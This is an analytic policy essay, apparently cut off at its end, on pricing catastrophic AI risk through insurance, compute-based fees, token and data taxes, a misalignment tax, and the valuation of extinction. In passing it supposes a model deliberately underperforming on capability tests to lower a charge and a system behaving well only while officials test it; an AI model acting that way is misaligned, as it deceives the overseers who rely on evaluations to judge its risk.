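Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, suggested a way to decide whether to fund risky research without putting a number on its benefits. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage from a project and add it to the project's cost. An experiment that needed $2 million for staff and equipment and carried $10 million of expected harm would compete for funding as a $12 million project. Scientists would judge whether it was worth that much, as they already do with other grants. A laboratory that found a safer way to run the experiment could ask for less. The proposal also called for larger research budgets to offset the charge, so that money would move from riskier projects to safer ones without the field shrinking.

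The working paper offered two ways to set the price, which the same three researchers developed in a journal article, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). In one, legislators would require laboratories to carry insurance and make them liable for accidents even when nobody had been careless. The article illustrates the need for such liability with a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began at a British research site with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

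Laboratories would also have to buy insurance, because many universities cover their own accidents and could not pay for a catastrophe. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk well, since they would lose money over time if they set premiums too low and lose customers if they set them too high. But a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt even the largest insurers. Premiums might also not pay for a good risk model, because so few laboratories do this work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggested a cap on liability for the whole industry and possibly a subsidy for the modelling. With a cap, however, premiums would not reflect the largest losses, which are the reason for the policy.

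The alternative was a central charge, with a state-appointed body estimating the risk and converting expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. A laboratory would have to pay before doing the work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thought the money would most naturally go to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to respond to a pandemic. This approach does not depend on insurers being willing to sell cover. But an assessor would not lose money by getting the estimate wrong, and laboratories or politicians could press for a figure that suited them.

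The central charge can also cover deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist group makes a virus with the help of a published paper. Victims would have to prove which paper the group used and then persuade a court to hold the laboratory responsible for a stranger's crime. An insurer that expected such lawsuits to fail would add almost nothing to the premium for misuse. A central assessor could charge for misuse without proving who was responsible, because it only has to estimate how much the research raises the chance of an attack. The difference could be large, since the Gryphon study concluded that the risks from malicious acts were at least as great as those from accidents. The risks from malicious acts are also harder to estimate, because they depend on what attackers want and are able to do. The working paper mentions a possible fix for the insurance approach, dividing the damages among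 laboratories according to their share of the field.

Neither paper calculates a price, but a rough calculation suggests that prices could vary widely. If a project had a one in 100 million chance of starting a pandemic that killed 100 million people, it would cause one expected death, and the charge would be $10 million at the rate per death that US agencies use. If the chance were one in a million, the charge would be $1 billion, far more than almost any research grant. In December 2017, the United States replaced its funding pause with reviews of individual projects, without a charge, so the idea remains untested.

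### How much of this applies to AI

A charge based only on computing power would work much like the old nuclear fee, which was easy to calculate but did not reward care. The European bank taxes also suggest that when a charge covers one source of danger, companies may cut back on that and take more risk elsewhere. For example, an AI developer might train a smaller model to reduce its bill and then release it with fewer safeguards.

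Deferred payments suit AI less well than nuclear power. The 95 reactors in the American scheme share a bill of about $15 billion. Five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match it, which the largest could afford. For a disaster that caused $10 trillion in harm, they would owe $2 trillion each. Farquhar and colleagues criticise the nuclear scheme because reactor owners need not set the money aside in advance, which leaves the industry with a large uninsured risk. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money beforehand and lose it if a disaster occurs. A surcharge after the event, as in terrorism insurance, could be collected only if insurers and the government were still functioning.

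Under the virus proposal, laboratories would have a reason to hide accidents and near misses if reporting them raised their charge, and AI developers would have the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that assessors could ignore recent accidents, or that the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums because of them. That would protect honest reporting, but assessors would lose some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. The loss would be especially serious for AI, where near misses may be the only accidents available to study.

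The banks' formula is the most attractive model for AI and also the hardest to copy. The FDIC can check whether a financial measure would have predicted past bank failures. Hundreds of US banks failed in the years after 2008 and left detailed accounts. Oil companies and their insurers have records of many spills, large and small. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, so an assessor could not check whether a developer's test results or security measures predict one.

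Nuclear insurance is a closer comparison. After more than 60 years, there have still been too few serious accidents to calculate premiums from losses, and Arceneaux and colleagues report that insurers rely mainly on judgement. But reactors run for decades, and their pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

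## How would a charge on AI developers be designed?

Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, relies on asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, which an assessor can do without a record of past ones. Trout would charge the fee on training runs, while other authors would base it on a model's use, its revenue, its training data or how misaligned it is.

### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

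Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. A developer that learned to produce the same model with half the operations would therefore have the same effective compute. A government body such as the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would estimate the factor. Trout does not name a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses one of 10²⁵ operations, without adjusting for efficiency, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

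The developer would owe a fee for each training run above the threshold, and the fee would rise with effective compute. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would set the estimate of how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey, with payments that reward honest answers. They might estimate how likely a particular disaster is within a set period if someone trains a model with a given amount of compute.

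These steps imply a formula, though Trout does not give one. For a run with effective compute x, the fee is p₁(x)H₁ + p₂(x)H₂ + …, where the agency sets each harm H and each probability p comes from the survey. Suppose the agency values one disaster at $1 trillion and another at $10 trillion, and the experts put their chances at one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for a given run. Each disaster adds $100 million, so the fee is $200 million. Halving both harm figures would halve the fee, so developers would have a reason to lobby the agency even if they could not sway the survey.

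The agency would repeat the survey perhaps once a year and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer could then look up the fee for a training run before committing to it, but a danger discovered just after one survey would not affect the fee until the next. Only developers that had answered the latest survey could train a new frontier model.

The program also needs a rule about who is liable for a disaster. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would follow the nuclear precedent and make developers strictly and exclusively liable, so victims could not sue anyone else. He reasons that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous. He would cap liability for disasters that insurers could cover, and expects that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without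 making it more careful. With a $200 billion cap, damages would cover only 2 percent of a $10 trillion disaster, and the upfront fee would have to account for the rest.

The law would expire on a set date or shift more of the risk to developers over time, as Congress did with nuclear insurance.

Trout calls the program insurance because the government would take over the developer's liability. He argues that the public already carries this risk, since no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry fail. The fee would make developers pay for that protection. The fee would also be a Pigouvian tax, because it would equal the expected harm to other people and a developer could avoid it by not training the model.

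### Equal compute, unequal safeguards

Trout wants developers to be able to lower their fees by reducing the risk. But if the fee depends only on effective compute, developers with the same effective compute pay the same amount, whatever other precautions they take. He also mentions an "individualized" fee, which would require survey questions about each developer, but does not explain how it would fit with a common scale.

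Suppose that Developer A and Developer B each do a training run of the same size, and that the only possible disaster would do $10 trillion in harm. A has a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. B spends $300 million on protecting its model from theft, testing it and blocking dangerous requests, which cuts its chance to one in 50,000. Experts who knew only the size of the runs would give each developer the average of the two probabilities, so each would face the same flat charge of $600 million.

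| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Spending on safeguards | $0 | $300 million |
| Flat charge | $600 million | $600 million |
| Total cost with the flat charge | $600 million | $900 million |
| Risk-rated charge | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Total cost with the risk-rated charge | $1 billion | $500 million |

The government collects $1.2 billion under either charge, but B is $300 million worse off than its careless rival under the flat charge and $500 million better off under the risk-rated one.

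A common scale would reward safety a little, because experts would lower their estimates in the next survey as developers improved. But all the developers would share the saving. If five developers were as careless as A and one of them adopted B's safeguards, the average expected harm would fall by $160 million. That developer would have spent $300 million to save $160 million on its next run, and each of its four rivals would also save $160 million without spending anything extra.

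An agency could instead multiply the flat charge by a safety factor, as the euro area does for banks. Even with the banks' narrow range of 0.8 to 1.5, A would pay $900 million and B $480 million, and the $420 million difference is more than B's safeguards cost. Faivre and Cen suggest lower charges for systems that do well on public safety tests. They warn that companies may learn to pass a test without reducing the danger much, so the agency would have to keep updating the tests. The agency could also base the discount on specific practices. Trout notes in his 2025 article that cyber insurers already refuse to cover some firms that lack basic login security.

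In that article he accepts that both insurers and governments will find it hard to price the risk of individual AI companies. Premiums would probably depend on rough measures such as the scale of a company's operations. Such premiums can discourage excessive development but give companies little reason to take more care. He now favours requiring a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they jointly own.

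### How well compute predicts capability

A safety factor needs a starting amount to multiply. Training compute is a convenient basis for that amount because developers plan it in advance, cloud companies keep records of it, and the charge can come due before a dangerous model exists. The charge would be fairer for some kinds of models than for others.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. For a given developer and release date, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance among the most capable models, but explained only about a third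 of the differences in scores across all 809.

Much of the remaining variation came from efficiency. Even within one company, models near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. A compute charge would therefore identify frontier developers fairly well but would be a poor guide to what smaller models can do. If the agency used one efficiency factor for the whole industry, it would undercharge the developers of the most efficient models, who would have no reason to point this out.

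The efficiency factor would also go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁴ at the slower rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the faster one. If the trend continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, officials would have no practical way to collect the charge.

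Developers can also add capability without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do so: letting a model compute for longer when it answers, training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), and fine-tuning an existing model, which usually takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that developers use about four units of compute to run models for every one they use in training. At that ratio, a charge on training alone would miss 80 percent of total compute, so the paper recommends counting both.

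An agency could avoid some of these problems by measuring capability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 tests. It models a model's expected score on a test as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. A better training method would raise C, and therefore the charge, without the developer having to reveal the method.

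If the charge depended on test results, a developer could make a model do badly on purpose to lower it. A single score also hides special skills. Several Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images. A charge based on overall capability could be too low for a model that was ordinary at most things and unusually good at designing viruses. Officials can test a model only once it is finished, so a developer could pay a deposit based on compute before the training run and settle the difference after testing.

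### Usage, revenue and training data

In *Position* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on tokens to replace lost taxes on wages. A 10 percent surcharge would add 10 cents to each dollar a customer spends on tokens. The number of tokens sold is only a partial measure of catastrophe risk. More use gives criminals more chances to get help from a model, but a thief could steal the model before anyone had bought a token. The surcharge would also apply at the same rate to safe and dangerous models.

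A company could lower its bill by reporting fewer tokens, since it can divide the same text into tokens in different ways and auditors cannot easily count reasoning that users never see. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts and would apply a standard rate when a check failed. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out the first two methods. They also consider a tax on compute, which may be easier to audit, but point out that a company could halve it by producing the same text with half the computation. A catastrophe charge based on compute would have the same flaw, because the model would be just as dangerous.

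Revenue is simpler to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. It roughly reflects how widely people use a system, but not how dangerous each use is. Like a tax on profits, a tax on revenue would miss a dangerous model that had not yet earned anything. Safeguards would lower a developer's tax only if they reduced its revenue by driving customers away.

Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training data in 2023. The simplest version multiplies the amount of data by the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model, and by a rate that depends on the type of data. The developer of a small medical model could then train it on many scans without owing much. In their example, the developer of a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what the training cost. Mertens and colleagues estimate training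 compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. The data tax is therefore close to a compute tax and does no more to reward safer conduct.

Sammet and Wale also considered a fee that would climb steeply for the largest models, but preferred one proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose a dangerous model would owe $1 trillion, and a breakthrough then halved the number of parameters it needed. A proportional fee would fall to $500 billion, which would still be prohibitive, while a steep one could shrink by a factor of a million. A proportional fee also removes the advantage of training in several small batches, because the fees add up to the same total. Trout's fee scale would require the same choice.

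One reader of the data proposal objected that the danger depends on how far a model goes beyond existing ones, so the first developer to reach a new level of capability creates a large risk and a latecomer with a similar model adds less. The reader suggested setting the threshold relative to the best current model. That would spare many harmless imitators, but it could also spare a reckless developer whose model was slightly behind the best one.

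### A charge on misalignment

The charges considered so far depend mainly on scale. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) suggests one that depends on behaviour. The tax would be R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. To find M, officials would first hold large public deliberations to collect people's considered views about the future they want. A language model would then predict the effects of the system's actions and estimate how well they fit those views. The tax on a system with $10 billion in revenue would be $1 billion if M were 0.1, and nothing if M were zero.

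Safer conduct lowers this bill directly, but the formula fits catastrophes badly. It uses revenue as a stand-in for a system's impact, so the developer of an unreleased system would owe nothing, however misaligned the system was. The tax also cannot exceed revenue, so if a system earned $2 billion and had an expected harm of $10 billion, its developer would pay at most $2 billion. If M is an average over many actions, a system that behaved well in all but one case in a million would have an M close to zero, even if that one case were a disaster. A system might also behave well only while officials were testing it.

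Konya and colleagues suggest that the tax could rise faster as M grows, but this would not help with a system whose M is close to zero. They leave superintelligence out of the proposal because the harm from a misaligned one might be unlimited. Replacing R with the size of a disaster and M with the probability that the system causes it would fix the formula's main faults. The formula would then give expected harm, but someone would again have to estimate the probability.

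Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to continue the behaviour it taxes, which is especially worrying when the harm is irreversible. A government can respond by banning some conduct outright. Konya and colleagues suggest a licence as an alternative to their tax, which would make it a crime to release a system that was too misaligned, possibly punishable by prison. Trout presents his program as an addition to safety regulation.

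### Modified models and public weights

Many companies take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on all training would push these companies to use unmodified models, even when further training would be beneficial.

Trout's rule would make the original developer responsible for later versions of its model too. That would give it a reason to build models that are hard to misuse, but a company that removed the safeguards would pay nothing. Sammet and Wale would charge each company for the data it adds. If the original developer had paid $1 billion, a company that added 0.1 percent more data would owe about $1 million, even if the new data taught the model to help with weapons. A mixed rule could charge the original developer for modifications it should expect, and charge a later company if it removed safeguards or added dangerous abilities,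 however little compute it used.

A charge is harder to design when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy and alter the model, and nobody can count its uses or withdraw it. Irwin and colleagues describe companies that run such models on their own machines as a core problem for a token tax, and suggest that governments could register advanced chips to find these companies. The original developer would still pay a fee on training, but it would be the same whether or not the developer published the weights. A charge based on risk would need a second payment at release, to cover harm that others might cause with the model.

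That payment could discourage free releases, which help researchers and small companies. Faivre and Cen mention that a tax aimed at profit-driven harms could exempt models with public weights. The exemption would make less sense for a catastrophe charge, because a free model can be as dangerous as a profitable one. However, the agency could exempt small models and charge larger ones only for the risk they add, which might be very little if equally capable weights were already public.

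### Internal use and relocation

A tax at the point of sale also misses models that a developer uses only inside its own company. Faivre and Cen expect such a tax to encourage companies to develop AI in-house. They suggest charging for each unit of computing in data centres, including those a company runs for itself. Trout's fee covers internal models because it applies to training, but the developer pays the same whether it runs one copy or a million. A training fee combined with a charge for all computing after training would cover internal models and rise with the number of copies run.

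If a run at the threshold cost $200 million in fees and a slightly smaller run cost nothing, many developers near the threshold would choose the smaller run. The agency could remove this jump in fees by charging only for compute above the threshold. Another reader of the data proposal suggested that a company could train several small models and combine them. One of the proposal's writers doubted that this would work for the most advanced systems. A rule that counted all the compute behind a product would cover it either way.

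Stopping developers from moving abroad is harder. Faivre and Cen note that a company can shift its data centres, training runs and reported profits to countries with lower taxes. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their tax where the customers are. A country could apply the same idea to catastrophe risk by allowing a company to sell a model only if it had paid the charge on the training run, wherever the run took place. A company facing a $1 billion charge would probably pay to stay in a country where it earned $3 billion in profit, but might leave one where it earned $500 million.

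Smaller countries would therefore do better to form a coalition with a single charge. Irwin and colleagues favour this approach and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But they note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. Even a coalition could not collect from a developer that trained its models elsewhere and sold nothing in member countries, although a disaster caused by that developer could still harm them.

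## How large would the charge be?

Whether a developer stays and pays the charge depends on its size. For loss of life, the charge is the expected number of deaths multiplied by about $10 million, the value of a statistical life. Property losses would add to the total, and any damages victims could expect to collect would reduce it. Faivre and Cen would also count the cost of public fear, which people bear even if no disaster happens.

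| Risk from one project | Expected deaths | Charge | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 of killing a million people | 100 | $1 billion | Less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash |
| One in a million of killing all 8 billion people | 8,000 | $80 billion | About 60 percent of Anthropic's cash |
| One in 10,000 of killing everyone | 800,000 | $8 trillion | About a quarter of US yearly output |
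| One in 100 of killing everyone | 80 million | $800 trillion | About 26 times US yearly output |

The figure for Anthropic's cash, $131 billion, comes from its October 2026 share filing. The figure for US output comes from Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school that puts 1 percent of that output at more than $310 billion.

The largest developers could pay the first charge easily and the second, $80 billion, with difficulty. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the second charge would equal about ten weeks of its revenue. It would equal 16 percent of the value of OpenAI, which investors valued at $500 billion in October 2025. The third charge is 20 times Alphabet's annual revenue, and the fourth is about seven times the world's annual output.

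### Charges that nobody can pay

No project could earn enough to justify an $800 trillion charge, so a charge of that size would work as a ban that the developer could lift by making the project safer. If each life is valued at $10 million, all 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A developer that could raise $100 billion could therefore pay the charge for an extinction risk of up to one in 800,000, and a developer that could raise $500 billion could pay it for a risk of up to one in 160,000. In this range the charge works like a safety standard that is looser for richer companies.

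A ban may be the right result if the estimate of harm is correct. But a legislature could also impose one unintentionally, because a hundredfold increase in the estimated risk would turn the $80 billion charge, which the largest companies could pay, into one that no company could.

Capping the charge at what developers can pay would avoid this, but it would bring back the main problem with damages. Suppose the cap is $100 billion and a developer's project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Cutting the risk to one in 100,000 would prevent 99.9 percent of the expected harm, but the remaining $800 billion would still exceed the cap, so the developer would owe $100 billion either way. The misalignment tax that Konya and colleagues suggested has the same flaw, with revenue as the cap.

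A fixed discount would do less damage than a cap. If the government charged a thousandth of the expected harm, the developer's bill would fall from $800 billion to $800 million when it made the improvement. Faivre and Cen, who call the expected harm from frontier AI "inherently speculative", point out that a government unsure of the true cost can deliberately set a tax too low and still raise money. But raising money matters little against extinction because, as Trout notes, governments would be as judgment-proof as companies. The charge is useful only if it changes what developers do, and with a discount they would still go ahead with many projects that do more harm than good.

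### Putting a value on mass death

The $10 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. People may not accept a much larger risk for the same amount of money per unit of risk.

A model in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how quickly the rate can change. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, considered how much extra consumption, A, a person would need to accept a probability q of death. If the person now consumes one unit a year, A must satisfy (1 − q)U(1 + A) = U(1), where U is the benefit from consumption. For very small risks, A is close to λq, where λ is the value of a life measured in years of consumption. Weitzman took λ to be about 100 and assumed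 that each extra unit of consumption adds less benefit than the one before.

With his values, a person would accept a 0.1 percent risk of death in exchange for about 0.11 years' worth of consumption, close to the simple rate's 0.1. A 0.5 percent risk would require a full year's worth, twice the simple rate. At 1 percent, no amount would be enough, because the benefit from consumption has a ceiling and the person is already within 1 percent of it. By this reasoning, $800 trillion is too low a price for a 1 percent risk of extinction.

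The amount people would pay to remove a risk is a different quantity, because it cannot exceed what they have. The $800 trillion comes to $100,000 for every person alive, about seven times the average person's yearly output. But an AI developer imposes its risk on people who never agreed to it, which is a reason to use the higher amount they would demand for accepting it.

The $10 million figure is also American. Estimates for poorer countries are usually lower, since people with less money spend less on safety. If the world average were $2 million, every charge in the table would fall by 80 percent. Many people would object to a formula that valued most foreign lives below American ones, especially when American companies largely created the risk. An agency could avoid this objection by using one value for everyone.

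Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the deaths. Weitzman thought that the usual value of a life might be much too small when civilisation is at stake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives an evolutionary reason for treating extinction differently from individual deaths. A person who takes a fatal risk may leave children behind, but humanity has no such protection against extinction. People's willingness to risk their own lives could therefore be a poor guide to how much risk humanity should take.

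Counting future generations could change the charge more than any of the factors above. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries counting one future generation as large as the present one. A newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average American, so he values each future life twice as highly, and the total loss from extinction triples. An $80 billion charge would become $240 billion. If an agency counted 8 trillion future people at $10 million each, the charge would be about $80 trillion.

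Agencies usually discount future benefits, and at 3 percent a year, a death 100 years from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no finite benefit could justify any risk of losing it. The choice of discount rate could therefore raise the charge from a few billion dollars to more than anyone could pay.

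### Benefits to other people

Developers are not paid for all the good they do for others, either. Suppose a project with a one in a million chance of killing everyone is worth $50 billion to its developer and another $100 billion to customers, beyond what they pay. The total benefit of $150 billion is more than the expected harm of $80 billion, but an $80 billion charge would stop the project because it is more than the developer's $50 billion gain.

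An agency could subtract the outside benefits from the charge, but it would then have to estimate them too. In this example the benefits exceed the expected harm, so the government would pay the developer $20 billion. The agency should subtract less if a safer project could provide the same benefits a few years later, because then the risky project adds only the value of having them sooner.

Economists have estimated how much risk the benefits of AI as a whole could justify. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, which economists call log utility, he finds society should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than that, the limit drops to 2 percent or less. It rises to about 25 percent if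 AI also halves death rates, since people would then be trading one risk of death for another.

Growiec and Prettner find a much lower limit of 0.28 percent. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent, that society discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and that the benefit of extra consumption declines somewhat faster than under log utility. The limit in their model is about 45 percent under log utility, and about 0.0005 percent if the benefit declines even faster than in the 0.28 percent case.

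These limits depend so heavily on one assumption about wealth that they are of little use to an agency setting a price. But they show how much the benefits can matter. At a risk of 0.28 percent, a charge based only on harm would be $224 trillion, enough to stop a technology that the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would barely accept.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The calculations so far cap the loss at 8 billion lives, each valued at a fixed price. Weitzman's 2009 paper is best known for arguing that the expected loss from a catastrophe may have no limit.

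If a disaster ten times larger is always 100 times less likely, larger disasters add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If it is only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing as larger disasters are included. Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

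Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. If changes in consumption followed a bell curve of known width, economists could treat an extreme collapse as almost impossible. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be greater than their estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly. Each further loss also does more harm as people get closer to starvation. In his model, the harm grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability falls only as a power of it. The harm therefore grows faster than the probability shrinks, however many observations economists have.

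Under Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, if consumption can fall to zero, people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tied it to the value of life, λ. The minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption when λ is 100 and 0.1 percent when λ is 1,000. The expected loss is then finite, and Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. But the size of the loss depends on a minimum that nobody knows how to choose. A charge for AI risk capped at 8 billion lives and $10 million per life has the same weakness.

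William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate policy, disputed how often the theorem applies. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Let c be consumption, and suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to cᵏ and its utility to −c¹⁻ᵅ. A smaller k means a fatter tail, and a larger α means more fear of ruin. The expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5.

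Nordhaus also considers the assumption about ruin unrealistic. He imagines that the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, the world should pay this even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, but real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention costs too much. This is a good reason to put some limit on the loss, but it doesn't solve the problem Weitzman had raised of what the limit should be.

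In another reply, Nordhaus points out that the worst outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision can change them. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much the world spends on asteroid defence. This argument is weaker against a charge on AI developers, because a developer can always avoid the risk by not building the system.

Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. But historical records cannot include human extinction, so they provide little evidence about the disasters that matter most here. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

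### What society should spend on safety

Other estimates start from the cost of reducing the risk. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much the United States should spend on making it safer. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and ignores future generations.

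The model's result is spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent, and the average was 8.1 percent of GDP. About 65 percent of the runs gave at least 1 percent of GDP, but a third gave zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

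The larger figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting point. He calculates that, at $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1 percent risk of death. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and remove only a third of the risk. The model appears to weigh the value of a life against only one year of lower consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. Counting all ten years would reduce the answer in the main example to zero.

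Some spending would still be worthwhile if the risk were a few times higher, or if the first few billion dollars did much more good than in the model. The second is plausible because the field has received so little money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at higher figures than Jones. They compare a risky AI with a perfectly safe one and calculate what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to have the safe one. Under log utility, with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, society would give up 87.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. It would give up at least 10 percent to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later.

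The first sacrifice, 87.5 percent of consumption, would set people back only about seven years if consumption grew by 30 percent a year. With 5 percent growth, society would still give up 71 percent, a setback of about 25 years. The calculation assumes that the money would buy complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve at any price.

A developer's charge should equal the expected harm from its project, whereas these amounts are estimates of what society should spend to reduce the risk. The two differ because only the best amount to spend depends on how well money reduces the risk. If no research could make a dangerous system safer, society should spend nothing on such research, as in some of Jones's runs. The developer should still be charged for the full expected harm, because it could decide not to build the system. If a $10 million test could remove $80 billion of expected harm,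 society should spend only $10 million, and the prospect of an $80 billion charge would give the developer ample reason to pay for the test.

Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, could pay for safety research. Its rate, however, would depend on the research budget rather than the expected harm.

### Dividing a risk among developers

Jones's 1 percent is also a risk from AI as a whole, to which many developers contribute. If 10,000 training runs each added an equal and separate part of that risk, each run would carry a risk of about one in a million, and its developer would owe $80 billion. Dividing the risk is harder when the danger from one company's system depends on what the others do.

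Suppose two companies have similar models, and a terrorist who steals either one could cause a disaster with an expected harm of $80 billion. If each company paid only for the risk it added to the other's, both would owe nothing, because the danger is the same with one model as with two. Now suppose one company's model can design a virus, the other's can run the laboratory that makes it, and neither is dangerous alone. Each company then adds the whole $80 billion, so together they would pay $160 billion, twice the expected harm.

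| | Either model is enough | Both models are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for the risk it adds to the other's | $0 each | $80 billion each |
| The companies split the expected harm equally | $40 billion each | $40 billion each |

An equal split works better when either model alone is enough to cause the harm. If each model is worth $30 billion to its owner, the two together are worth less than the harm they do. Charging each owner $40 billion stops both models, while charging nothing lets both go ahead.

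When a catastrophe would require both models, charging each company for the risk it adds works better than splitting the charge equally. If each model is worth $50 billion, the best outcome is for only one company to go ahead, which produces $50 billion of value and no danger. Splitting the $80 billion risk equally would charge each company $40 billion, so both would go ahead, for a net gain of only $20 billion. Charging each company the full $80 billion if both go ahead would deter the second, since its model is worth less than the charge.

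If the charge covered only the risk each developer added, developers would have a reason to say that their own models add none. Jones describes each laboratory as reasoning that the danger will be much the same even if it slows down, because its rivals will carry on. Every laboratory could use that argument to ask to be charged nothing.

Courts already divide joint harms. On AXRP, Weil discussed a case in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. He said that in most US states, victims can collect all their damages from any liable company, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Other states let victims collect from each company only its own share. The shares usually depend on how badly each company behaved, a standard Weil said is harder to apply when companies are liable without having been careless.

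An agency could bill a group of developers for their joint risk and make each member responsible for any part the others failed to pay. Members would then have a reason to watch one another's safety, as American nuclear operators do. The developers would still have to agree on their shares before anyone knew whose system would fail.

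## What could the probability estimates rest on?

Every charge calculated so far has started from an assumed probability of disaster. Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, an agency would have to rely on surveys of experts, forecasting panels or models of how an attack might unfold, and the resulting estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### Why past frequencies do not help

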